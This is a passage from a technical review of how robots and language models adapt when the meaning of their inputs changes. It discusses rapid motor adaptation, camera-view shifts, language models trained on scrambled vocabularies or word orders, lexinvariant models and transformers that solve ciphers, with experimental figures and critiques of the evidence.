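A robot's readings can also change their meaning while staying in the same order. On a slippery floor or under a heavy load, a familiar command produces an unfamiliar movement. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for rapid motor adaptation, trained a four-legged robot to cope with this in two phases, both in simulation:

1. The simulator supplies 17 numbers *e* that describe the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder μ compresses them to eight, z = μ(*e*). The encoder and the walking policy, which receives z along with the robot's readings and previous action, learn together by trial and error.
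2. A second module, φ, learns to estimate z from the last half second of readings and actions. Its training minimises ‖φ(history) − z‖².

The real robot has no access to *e*, so it relies on φ. During the second phase the robot walks using φ's own estimates, which are poor at first, so φ also learns from stumbles. These are the success rates in simulation under conditions somewhat more extreme than in training:

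| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Receives the true z | 76.2% |
| Estimates z from movement (RMA) | 73.5% |
| Trained to cope without any description | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 conditions instead of z | 56.5% |
| RMA without the estimating module | 52.1% |

The team then ran the same policy on a real 12-kilogram robot without further training. The robot, its feet wrapped in plastic, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs, and it walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70%, although its training included no stairs. It never failed on sand or mud. It often carried a 12-kilogram load. Without the estimating module, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms but failed to move forward. The indoor figures come from only about five trials per condition.

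When the robot slipped on the oil, two of the eight numbers changed, and they stayed changed after it regained its normal rhythm. Two others jumped when someone threw a 5-kilogram bag onto the robot's back. So the description changes with the robot's conditions, and the loss of performance without φ shows that the policy uses it. But plots of a few numbers from single runs cannot establish what each number means.

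The description only has to lead to the right action, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that it is otherwise correct. Conditions with the same effect on movement can share one description, which may be why estimating z worked better than estimating the 17 conditions. The description keeps what matters for walking, so it could be of little use for another task, such as weighing the load.

Half a second of movement is too short to identify a completely unfamiliar body. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained a transformer with a memory of up to about 18 seconds on about 100,000 computer-generated robots. The model covered an average of 96% of the distance to the goal on ten new simulated robots, and 98% after five seconds of practice. A transformer with a short memory covered 78%, even though it received a description of each body.

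The same policy adapted to damage on real robots. After the team locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it walked on the other three legs within two to three seconds. When they cut off the lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before moving forward with large swings of its thighs. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell at first but walked steadily on its third attempt, because the policy's memory carried over between attempts.

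Liu and colleagues also recorded the average output of the transformer's second layer for four humanoid robots. The activations were similar at first but formed separate clusters after five seconds. The researchers interpret the clusters as internal models of the different bodies. However, different bodies move differently and produce different sensor readings, so the clusters could reflect how each robot was walking.

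### Measuring the change directly

A robot can also measure how its commands work before it starts a task. *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (2026) describes one that makes small test movements and fits a matrix J such that

Δx ≈ J Δu,

where Δu is the change in the commands and Δx the resulting movement of the hand. Suppose the first command moves the hand sideways and the second moves it forwards, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The test movements reveal the exchange in J. To move 3 units forwards and 5 sideways, the robot then sends 5 on the first channel and 3 on the second.

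Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, make a similar measurement while the robot works. For each movement, a model trained on the original robot calculates which command would normally have produced it. If the robot moves only half as far as it should, this calculated command ν is half the command x that it received. RoboAda compares three explanations for each direction of movement: nothing has changed; the response has a new scale and offset, ν = ax + b; or the response depends on the robot's state, as when it picks up a load. RoboAda gives more weight to explanations that predict new movements correctly. If the second explanation is right, it sends (p − b)/a to produce a planned movement p. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and p = 4, it sends 6, which produces 0.5 · 6 + 1 = 4.

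RoboAda leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its commands after the policy has chosen them. Across five simulated robot policies and eleven physical changes, RoboAda raised the average success rate from 27.8% to 62.9%. On one of these policies, it reached 69.6%, compared with 44.8% for the paper's adaptation of the RMA approach.

This is much stronger evidence about content than the plots of RMA's eight numbers, because the researchers knew the true change. When the robot carried out 30%, 50% or 70% of each command, the estimated scale reached the true value after four to six batches of commands. It stayed at 1 when nothing had changed. On changes of scale, offset and delay, RoboAda succeeded 77.9% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a version given the true values and 29.2% for the unaided policy. But RoboAda could find only the kinds of change its designers had chosen in advance. Its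 scale and offset apply to each direction separately, so they could not describe two exchanged directions.

### When the camera moves

Moving a robot's camera changes every image according to one rule, though it also hides some parts of the scene and reveals others. Most current policies perform poorly after such a move. *InfiNoVA* (2026) reports that a policy trained on one view succeeded 7.5% of the time when tested from random views, and that training on artificially generated views raised this to 40.5%.

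Zhang, Jin and colleagues found in *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) that policies do not reliably adapt to a new camera view during a task. One policy, X-VLA, succeeded in 68.2% of tasks with the original camera but in only 1.3% when the camera had moved before the start, even though it had the whole task to observe the effects of its movements. It succeeded in 12.4% when the camera moved partway through, probably because it had already made some progress. Another policy, HiMem-WAM, had similar success rates in the same three conditions, at 72.5%, 68.8% and 72.6%.

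Part of the problem may be that policies make too little use of camera images. In *ViewPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that several policies relied on the robot's joint readings as a shortcut. They trained a policy on images alone and had it locate the robot's hand and the relevant objects relative to the camera, which raised the success rate at unseen viewpoints from 37.4% to 78.4%.

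Other methods change the picture or the commands. *Homeward* (2026) translates the input literally, by reconstructing the view from the original camera and giving it to the unchanged policy. Only some of a policy's outputs should be invariant to the camera's position. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) notes that the right movement stays the same when the camera moves, while a prediction of the next picture has to change. Even the movement stays the same only if the policy expresses it relative to the robot's base. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) instead expresses movements relative to the camera, so the link between sight and action does not depend on where the camera is.

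In *Visual Calibration Enables World Models as Zero-Shot Simulators*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer from examples how a robot arm's commands correspond to its movements. The model receives short clips of the arm moving in each direction and rotating about each axis, then predicts video of the arm from its commands. During training, the team randomly reversed, exchanged and rescaled the three directions of movement in the commands but left the video unchanged. The same command could therefore correspond to different movements, and the model had to infer the current correspondence from the clips or from the arm's recent movements.

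In one unfamiliar simulator, the model's visual error was 0.049 with the clips and 0.071 without them, compared with 0.178 for the best earlier model. With a real arm of an unfamiliar type, the clips made little difference (0.039 with them and 0.042 without), presumably because the recent movements already showed most of the link. The large advantage over earlier models cannot be attributed to the exchanged directions alone, since the models also differed in other ways. Giving the model clips from the wrong camera would test more directly whether its predictions depend on the clips.

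## Language models retrained on altered English

A language model has to infer a changed vocabulary or word order from the altered text alone, whereas a robot can move to find out which sensor is which. Comparing real languages makes it hard to separate the effects of different changes, because languages such as English and Japanese differ in vocabulary, word order and script all at once. *Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022) therefore changed English in one respect at a time.

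### One change at a time

The experiments used three models that had learned by filling in hidden words: RoBERTa and DeBERTa, trained on English, and XLM-R, trained on many languages. The test was GLUE, a set of nine English tasks. In two of them, the model judges whether a single sentence is grammatical (CoLA) or whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2). In the others, it compares two texts, for example to rate their similarity (STS-B) or to decide whether one follows from the other (MNLI).

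A program changed the word order by rearranging noun and verb phrases to follow the patterns of French, Japanese, or a mixture of the two. Other versions reversed every sentence or shuffled its words randomly, though random shuffling is not a systematic distortion.

The researchers changed the vocabulary by altering the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token, and left the text unchanged. They either shuffled the rows, so that each token received another token's embedding, or replaced them with random numbers. They also tried four other tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, each with new random embeddings. Two of these, one made for French and one for Dutch, split English text poorly.

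Some models were fine-tuned directly on the altered tasks. Others were first trained to fill in hidden words in 15 million tokens of altered Wikipedia text, about 0.45% of the amount used in RoBERTa's original training. The table gives RoBERTa's average score out of 100 over the nine tasks, calculated from the paper's scores for each task.

| Version of English | Fine-tuning only | With 15 million tokens first |
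|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 80 |
| French word order | 74 | 79 |
| Japanese word order | 75 | 78 |
| French noun phrases, Japanese verb phrases | 73 | 77 |
| Reversed | 72 | 75 |
| Random order | 70 | 73 |
| Shuffled or random embeddings (seven versions) | 48–64 | 65–67 |

The other two models showed the same pattern, and so did RoBERTa when the researchers fine-tuned it on one task in languages other than English.

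CoLA accounts for about 70% of the loss from French word order. RoBERTa's score on it fell from 58 to 16, then recovered to 45 with the further training. A new word order hardly affected scores on most other tasks, and even random order lowered the score for spotting duplicate questions only from 91 to 90. Many GLUE tasks can be done largely without the original order, so the small losses don't show that the model had restored it. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) examines a RoBERTa trained from the start only on randomly ordered sentences. A probe for grammatical structure recovered at best 9% of the links between words from this model's activations, compared with 82% for BERT, a similar model trained on normal text.

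Vocabulary changes did far more damage, and the quality of the tokeniser made no further difference. Wu and colleagues report that shuffled embeddings did significantly better than random ones before the further training. In their detailed table, two versions score 63 and 64 while the other five score 48 to 50, but the two high-scoring columns are labelled as the French and Dutch tokenisers, so the column labels are probably in the wrong order. This doesn't affect the main result, since all seven versions end up between 65 and 67.

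### A solution that training does not find

The shuffled table is puzzling because a model needs no new knowledge to undo the shuffle. Putting the rows back in their old order cancels it exactly, just as rearranging the first-layer weights cancels a shuffle of pixels. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proves that a model that also outputs tokens needs its output table rearranged in the same way.

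However, gradient descent cannot swap two rows in one step. It can only shift them gradually, using gradients that pass back through later layers, which at first receive scrambled input. Fine-tuning also changes those later layers, so they may lose some of the learned processing that made the old arrangement worth restoring.

Rare words make this harder. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most frequent 2% of tokens made up half of its English text, while the least frequent 36% made up only 4%. If RoBERTa's 50,000 or so tokens are distributed similarly, each of the rarest 36% would occur about 30 times on average in 15 million tokens, which is little evidence for finding that token's row of several hundred numbers.

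Models recover quickly from a change of vocabulary when the new tokens are first matched to old ones. *TokAlign* (2025) gives a trained model a new vocabulary by finding the old tokens that each new one resembles and building its starting embedding from theirs. Pythia models recovered an average of 98% of their performance after 5,000 training steps. In a follow-up, *TokAlign++* (2026), better matching was associated with lower error at the first training step. The task is easier than Oolong's because the old and new vocabularies share some tokens, but the results suggest that the later layers remain usable and that the hard part is matching the tokens.

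### Shifting the vocabulary by 1,000

Even without the correspondence, earlier training is worth something. Kao and Lee (2021), in *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?*, replaced each token *i* in the GLUE texts with token

(*i* + 1000) mod D,

where D is the size of the vocabulary. With BERT's 30,522 tokens, number 5 becomes 1,005 and number 30,000 becomes 478. A review beginning "his healthy sense of satire" turned into one beginning "canadian franzme 1988pia leader". They then fine-tuned BERT on the altered tasks, without any further practice at filling in words, and compared it with an untrained network of the same design. They also gave BERT new random embeddings and fine-tuned it on ordinary text.

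| Task | BERT, ordinary text | BERT, shifted text | Untrained network, shifted text | BERT with random embeddings, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Positive or negative review (SST-2) | 92.2 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 86.7 | 77.8 | 8.3 | 19.0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 87.4 | 81.2 | 69.3 | 78.7 |
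| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 91.2 | 80.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 |
| Average of all tasks used | 80.9 | 66.6 | 53.2 | 55.9 |

Pretraining raised BERT's score by 13 points on English text in which adding 1,000 to every token's ID had stripped the tokens of their meaning. Exchanging tokens at random gave nearly the same result (65.9 with pretraining, 52.7 without), so BERT was not exploiting the regularity of the shift. A BERT trained only on Chinese scored 66.4 on the shifted English, almost the same as the English BERT, so the gain did not come from knowledge of English words.

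The results on individual tasks suggest that pretraining mainly helped BERT match tokens between texts. It helped on every task that compares two texts and on neither of the tasks that judge a single sentence. More than half of the average gain came from rating similarity, and a model can do much of that by checking which tokens occur in both sentences, without knowing what they mean. Judging a film review depends on knowing what the words mean, and BERT did slightly worse on that task than the untrained network.

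Kao and Lee did not test this explanation, but the Oolong results fit it. The two better versions in Oolong's table scored 74 and 77 on similarity, while the other five scored between 6 and 9. The two better versions had no clear advantage on film reviews.

Token matching could also explain why random embeddings did worse than shifted ones, although neither carries the right meanings. The layers that compare tokens learned to do so with trained embeddings, which a shifted vocabulary still uses. When Kao and Lee assigned the symbols of non-text data to tokens never used in BERT's training, BERT lost its advantage over the untrained network.

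Comparing two texts cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT also beat the untrained network on single sequences that were not language, after the researchers assigned each symbol to an arbitrary token. It averaged 64.4 against 49.5 on proteins, 85.8 against 77.7 on DNA, and 35.7 against 22.8 on recognising composers from the notes of their music. With only 1% of this data, both networks learned their training examples almost perfectly, but BERT still did better on new ones, so pretraining did more than speed up learning.

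Kao and Lee tested several possible explanations, but none was sufficient. BERT's attention patterns on proteins resembled those of an untrained network more than those of a model trained on proteins. BERT also did no better on measures of how stable training should be. The kind of text used in pretraining did matter. Random tokens barely improved the protein score (from 48.5 to 49.3), while nested brackets raised it to 57.0 and text in Kannada, an Indian language, to 60.4.

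### From brackets to English

Brackets are useful here because they have structure but no word meanings at all. Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, trained small models of 8 million parameters on three artificial languages and then fine-tuned them on simple English stories:

- In the nested language, every opening bracket has a matching closing one, and pairs may contain each other but not cross.
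- In the flat language, pairs may cross.
- The shuffled flat language adds a second pattern: each group of 16 tokens uses only eight types of bracket, so the model can narrow down the next token by keeping track of those already used.

At first, English training changed only the embeddings and output table, so the model's other parameters were learned entirely from brackets. Prediction error was measured as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The error on English was 2.8 after the nested language, 2.7 after the flat one and 2.4 after the shuffled one. When training could also change the last layer and some scaling values, these errors fell to 2.4, 2.4 and 2.0. A model trained entirely on English reached 1.2. An error of 2.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9%, and 1.2 to about 30%.

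After bracket training, the embeddings formed two clusters, one for opening brackets and one for closing brackets. The word embeddings did not form two such clusters after fine-tuning on English. Probes could predict parts of speech and word frequency from the new English embeddings better than chance. They did about equally well for all three bracket languages, but clearly worse than for the model trained on English. Budnikov and Yamshchikov conclude that the later layers had not passed on bracket structure directly, and that English training had adapted those layers' computations "in arbitrary ways". They compare this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed network produces many varied signals and training only adjusts how they are used.

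That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Their tables include no untrained network with its inner layers frozen in the same way, so we can't tell how much came from brackets and how much any fixed layers would have provided. Embeddings are also the wrong place to look for a skill located in attention. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads (the separate units that perform attention) that had formed during training on artificial languages remained crucial for English grammar tests. In a model with a billion parameters, this earlier training cut the total training text needed by a third.

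*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) also points to attention. The researchers trained models first on sequences from cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and then on language. Resetting the attention weights between the two stages destroyed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. Attention heads that look back to an earlier occurrence of the current token were also 22 times as common in the prepared models as in untrained ones. Heads of this kind work with any vocabulary and would help BERT with shifted text. However, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), a study of several languages, concludes that artificial languages do not always help.

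### English paired with an altered copy

So far, models have trained on altered English only after learning ordinary English. Training a model on both at once makes it easier to test whether it connects them, because researchers can teach it something in one version and ask about it in the other.

In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) pretrained models on English, French, Hindi or Arabic together with an altered copy of the same language. The copy had a new symbol for every token, a new word order, or both. They then fine-tuned each model on a task in the original language and tested it on the copy. When only the symbols were new, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was just 1 point lower than after fine-tuning on the copy. A model that had not seen the copy in pretraining fell 37 points short. The pretrained model had never practised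 the task in the new symbols, so re-mapping practised inputs to answers cannot explain its success.

Combining new symbols with reversed sentences was much harder. For English, the gap grew to 19 points, compared with 2 or 3 for either change alone. To find out why, Deshpande and colleagues measured alignment, the share of tokens whose nearest neighbour among the copy's embeddings was their own counterpart. Across the different pairings, models with higher alignment generally transferred better, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on this task. Input translation would produce high alignment.

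Later experiments with copied vocabularies were much less successful. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained models to predict the next token in two copies of English that differed only in their symbols. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. When the text was split evenly between the copies, perplexity was 26.1 in each, slightly worse than the 25.3 of a model trained on only one half of the text. The embeddings of matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, so they were practically unaligned.

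An uneven split worked better. With 90% of the text in one copy and 10% in the other, perplexity in the rare copy was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that 10% alone, and the similarity of matching embeddings rose to 0.28. But when the model trained on only the original in the first half and only the copy in the second, its perplexity in the copy was 31.4, worse than the 25.3 of a model trained on the copy from scratch. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the lower learning rate in the second half was responsible. The copy's embeddings were also untrained at the switch, and untrained embeddings had removed BERT's advantage in Kao and Lee's experiments.

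Gaber's team tested whether facts cross from one copy to the other. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks, and scattered paraphrases of each through the training text. A fact appeared up to 1,000 times in each copy. They then fitted the accuracy on questions in copy A with

accuracy = α + β(A) · N(A) + β(B) · N(B),

where N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each copy. The ratio β(B)/β(A) is the value of reading a fact in the other copy. If 100 appearances in copy A add 5 points and 100 in copy B add half a point, the ratio is 10%.

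| Two copies of English, 360 million parameters | Value of a fact from the other copy | Similarity of matching embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate symbols | −2.6% | 0.01 |
| Same symbols, exchanged in one copy | −2.6% | not reported |
| Separate symbols, with words from both copies mixed in 60% of documents | 71.8% | 0.69 |
| Separate symbols, with identical starting embeddings | 78.6% | 0.94 |

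The negative values are within measurement error of zero. The largest model in any of these experiments, with 7 billion parameters, did no better, with a value of −1.5% and a similarity of 0.01.

The model had learned the structure of English twice, in two separate sets of embeddings with much the same geometry. Words close together in one set were usually close together in the other, and a single linear map could bring many matching tokens near each other. Because the model had not connected the two sets, this is neither input translation nor re-mapping. Each set may be a faithful representation on its own, but facts learned through one remain unavailable through the other.

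It is not clear why Deshpande's models connected the copies so much better. They did best when both halves contained the same sentences, but Gaber and colleagues also tried identical text and measured only −0.1%. The difference between facts and skills cannot fully explain the results either, because Schäfer's team tested GLUE tasks and found poor transfer after an even split. Deshpande's models were small, filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and kept a few special markers common to both copies. Earlier research had found that shared markers and limited capacity aid alignment, but none of these studies varied each factor separately.

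Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that a model trained on eight copies of English with separate random embeddings needed five times as many steps to reach the same error as a model trained on one. They showed that this slowdown comes from training, not from a limit on what the network can represent. When they trained a model on one version and then copied its embeddings and output table to create up to eight, its error rose briefly, then returned to its old course within 2% of the original training time. A model that started with identical embeddings for all copies also learned as fast as one with a single version.

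Howe and Wingate also tried to teach models how the tokens correspond by presenting the same passage first in one copy of the vocabulary and then in another. The models soon predicted the second passage almost perfectly, so they had learned the correspondence. Yet with two copies, their predictions on ordinary passages did not improve. They improved only with more copies, and a model of about a billion parameters needed eight copies and translations in half of its training data. A model can therefore apply the rule that links two vocabularies when both versions of a passage are in its context, without using the rule to transfer what it learns in one vocabulary to the other.

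## Language models trained so that no symbol has a fixed meaning

The models that learned English twice could do so because every token kept its own embedding throughout training. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) instead gave every symbol a new random embedding in each text, so their model cannot learn that *e* is a common letter or that *u* usually follows *q*. It has to infer what each symbol does from how the current text uses it.

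### Predicting text without knowing the key

Let π be a relabelling, a rule that exchanges the symbols of a vocabulary one for one. A language model is lexinvariant if

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) for every relabelling π.

For example, it must give "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability, because replacing *a* with *e*, *b* with *c* and so on turns one into the other. The model is invariant to such replacements by design, so a cipher that exchanges letters is no harder for it than plain English, which it also has to decipher.

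Huang's team drew a list of random numbers for each symbol at the start of every text and used the same lists to read off the model's predictions. The model is otherwise an ordinary transformer. Strictly, the equation holds for the average over these random draws.

The best predictions that a lexinvariant model can make follow from a Bayesian formula. Let p be the true distribution of ordinary text, let π be the unknown key that relabelled it, and let π⁻¹ be the rule that decodes it. Then

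p′(next | text) = Σ p(π⁻¹(next) | π⁻¹(text)) · P(π | text),

where the sum runs over all keys. The first factor is ordinary language modelling on the decoded text. The second is the probability of the key given the text so far, and it is high if decoding with that key gives likely English. The formula describes ideal predictions. A network can come close to them without calculating the two factors separately, and it could not go through all the keys one by one, since 26 letters alone allow about 4 × 10²⁶.

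Huang and colleagues illustrate the formula with a language that has only two texts, babbbb and ababab, both equally likely. Relabelling gives four possibilities:

| Ordinary text | With the letters kept | With the letters swapped |
|---|---|---|
| babbbb | babbbb | abaaaa |
| ababab | ababab | bababa |

After "aba", two of the four possibilities still fit, ababab with the letters kept and abaaaa with the letters swapped. Each key has a probability of one half, so the next letter is equally likely to be *a* or *b*. If it is *b*, the letters were kept and the rest must be "ab"; if it is *a*, they were swapped and the rest must be "aa". A model with fixed letters could predict the rest of the text after the first letter, but the lexinvariant model does worse only at the fourth letter.

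### When text alone reveals a distortion

The swap in this example can be detected because no ordinary text begins with "baba". Now suppose the language consists of "aab" and "bba", again equally likely. Swapping the letters turns each string into the other, so the language stays the same. After "aa", one key decodes the text as "aa", which continues with *b*. The other decodes it as "bb", which continues with *a*, and that key writes *a* as *b*. Both keys give the same prediction, so you can't tell which is right, however much text you see.

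The same reasoning applies to any language. Unlabelled text can reveal a relabelling only if the relabelling changes the statistics of the language. If swapping two symbols leaves the probability of every text unchanged, the keys with and without the swap fit any text equally well. They also make the same predictions, so being unable to tell them apart does not reduce accuracy. Two rare surnames may be almost interchangeable.

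The ambiguity matters when a task requires the true correspondence. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, study programs that learn to turn one kind of picture into another from two unpaired collections, such as upright and rotated handwritten digits. A program that only makes its results match the second collection as a whole may turn a 7 into a different rotated digit. The same problem arises with a quantity x that follows a bell curve with mean μ. Replacing x by 2μ − x mirrors the curve onto itself, so mirroring x and then applying the true rule matches the second collection just as well as applying the true rule alone.

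One correct pair can resolve this. If x is μ + 1, the mirrored rule gives the result for μ − 1, which doesn't match the pair. Only a pair exactly at the mean would fail to reveal the error. Shrestha and colleagues prove that one randomly chosen pair is enough if each input number affects only some of the output numbers, in a pattern unique to that input number. With real pictures, which meet such conditions only roughly, up to ten pairs usually gave sensible results.

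### How much text the model needs

Huang's team proved that the ideal lexinvariant predictions p′ approach the true ones p as the text gets longer. For a vocabulary of *d* symbols and a text of length T, the average difference satisfies

(1/T) Σ ‖p − p′‖₁ ≤ ε

with a probability above 1 − δ, once

T ≥ (d/ε⁴) · polylog(d, 1/ε, 1/δ).

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of all possible next symbols. The last factor grows slowly, so the length needed grows nearly in proportion to the size of the vocabulary. The result holds for any language.

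This is because p′ averages over all *d*! = 1 · 2 · … · *d* keys, so it gives a text at least 1/*d*! of the probability that a model with the correct key would. Its total extra error, measured in logarithms, is at most ln(*d*!), which is less than *d* ln *d*. This limit stays the same however long the text is, so the extra error per symbol shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. In the example with two letters, there are 2! = 2 keys, and all the extra error comes from the one uncertain guess at the fourth letter.

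The guarantee is very conservative. For 128 characters and an ε of 0.1, *d*/ε⁴ is already 1.28 million, before multiplying by the other factor. In practice, a model with 150 million parameters came close to a standard model of the same size much sooner. On a large mixed collection of text, its perplexity after 511 characters was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the standard model. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 30% and 50% for the correct next character. The gap in perplexity had started at about nine times the standard model's perplexity.

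The gap closed much more slowly with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Most of these tokens never occur in a 512-token text, and a lexinvariant model must treat all tokens that have not yet occurred as equally likely, so it cannot predict the word "coffee" before the text has used it. The gap closed faster on program code, whose strict structure makes it clear sooner what each symbol does.

The training also helped in one test, where the model received a short table of arbitrary pairs, such as A→2 and C→4, and had to complete "C→". The lexinvariant character model got 91.8% right, compared with 48.5% for the standard one. Part of this advantage came from the rare symbols in the test. Drawing symbols as often as they occur in normal text raised the standard model's accuracy to 72.8%, and among models trained on Wikipedia, the standard one then beat the lexinvariant one by 75.6% to 63.5%.

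Full lexinvariance is impractical because every text would have to define its own words and supply all the necessary facts. Later designs apply it only to symbols that are interchangeable, such as the variable names in a formula. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) gives each of these symbols an embedding with a shared part that marks it as a variable and a random part that distinguishes it from the others. The resulting models handled new variable names in logic problems better than models trained on many renamed examples. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) describes a transformer with the same goal.

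### Reading the key with a probe

A lexinvariant model continues an enciphered text in the same cipher and never outputs the plain text. To find out whether the true letters can still be identified from its activations, Huang's team trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict the true character at each position from the final layer's activation there. They left the language model unchanged.

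The team then enciphered the lowercase letters of 1,000 texts. For each cipher letter, they took the probe's most frequent answer within a window of 100 characters. In the last window of each text, the resulting key was 99.6% correct on average. The probe's single answers may have been less accurate than the key, because voting removes scattered errors. If a letter occurred seven times and the probe was right 70% of the time, independently, the most frequent answer would be right at least 87% of the time.

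In another test, the team replaced every *b* in a story with *z*, so that a man carried a "zat". The probe's probabilities soon narrowed to *b*, *h*, *c* and *m*, which would make the object a bat, hat, cat or mat. After words such as "zy" and "zackward", only *b* remained likely.

The language model must have gathered the evidence needed to decipher each symbol. The probe received one activation at a time, so it could not count letters across the text, and the random embeddings kept it from memorising symbols. But the probe may have done the final step of identifying the letter from that evidence. For example, an activation might record only that the current symbol makes up 12% of the letters and often ends words, and the probe might have learned that this description fits *e*.

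Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels are unrelated to the language, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

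| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe was hardly more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. But control scores also depend on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that these scores fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights.

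This control would need changing for the cipher probe. If every true *e* were labelled *q*, and every other letter had its own fixed label, the probe would learn new names for the letters, and a high score would not count against it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swaps the labels of whole sequences. In its symbol-tracking experiments, the control probes stayed at the guessing rate, while nearly all the real probes scored close to 100%. A similar result for the cipher probe would rule out memorisation, but not the possibility that the probe turns letter statistics into letters.

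A comparison with simple features of the text would test that possibility more directly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends placing each probe's score between a floor, which is the best score that such features allow, and a ceiling, which is the best that the full input allows:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For the cipher, researchers could train the same probe on counts of how often each symbol occurs and which symbols surround it, instead of on activations. Suppose the highest possible accuracy is 100%. If the counts gave a key that was 90% correct, the language model's activations, at about 99.6%, would make up 96% of the shortfall. If the counts gave 99.5%, the activations would make up only 20%. Huang's team reported no such comparison.

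Garg calculated floors for published probes by giving a simple classifier only the text. Probes that read chat users' age, gender, education and social status from a model's activations had 94% to 98% accuracy, while the text-only classifier reached 92% to 98%. Probes for whether a statement is true exceeded their floor by much more. After training on comparisons of numbers, they judged translations from Spanish with 97% accuracy, while the text-only classifier scored 49%.

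Huang's team did not change the model's activations to test whether it also uses the information the probe reads. Such a test would alter the part of an activation that marks a symbol as *b* so that it marks *h* instead, then check whether the model continues the text as if the symbol stood for *h*. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) suggests that a lexinvariant model may still form something like a fixed vocabulary in its later layers and attach new symbols to it. This fits the probe result, because a single probe with fixed weights worked for every key, so the activations for a given letter must have something in common whichever symbol stands for it.

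### Networks trained to solve ciphers

When a network is trained to output the plain text, its output shows whether it has found the key, so no probe is needed. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on quotations, each enciphered with a randomly chosen key. The model received the correct plain text during training but only the enciphered text in the tests.

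On texts shorter than 128 characters, ALICE got 1.09% of characters wrong on average, compared with 7.68% for the best earlier method. On longer texts, its error was 0.06%. The cipher left spaces and punctuation unchanged, which revealed word lengths and gave ALICE some easy characters that counted towards its score.

ALICE still often made five or more errors on texts of fewer than 30 characters, some of which no solver could read with certainty. Identifying the right key among 26! possibilities takes about 88 bits of information. English is predictable enough that each letter provides about 3.2 bits for ruling out wrong keys, so a text needs about 88/3.2 ≈ 28 letters before only one reading is likely to make sense.

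ALICE learned a general method only when it trained on enough different ciphers. Shen and Smith kept the number of training examples the same and changed only the number of different keys. With 1,000 keys, ALICE learned its training ciphers but did poorly on new ones. With 1,500, it solved new ones almost perfectly. The network in *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (2026) learned only one pool of shared keys and failed on ciphers from outside that pool.

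Unlike a lexinvariant model, ALICE gives each cipher letter the same embedding in every text, although the letter's meaning changes. Shen and Smith expected this to hurt performance and built a version whose embeddings depend on the text, but it did no better. The later layers can evidently infer a letter's meaning even when its embedding contains no information about it.

In another version, the network must first produce a table that matches each cipher letter to a different plain letter, then apply it to get the answer. The key is visible, and the answer certainly depends on it. This version made slightly more errors on short texts (1.27%). The standard version, which has no table, sometimes matched two cipher letters to the same plain letter, which this kind of cipher does not allow.

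Shen and Smith also tracked the solution from layer to layer by applying the final decoding step early. In one quotation, the output of the version with the table had "icarination" in place of "imagination" after layer 8, "iralination" after layer 9, and the correct word after layer 10. Probes on the standard version produced texts with roughly the right letter counts even in early layers, but longer strings of letters matched the plain text only in later layers. The researchers compare this to how people often start with letter frequencies and then look for words.

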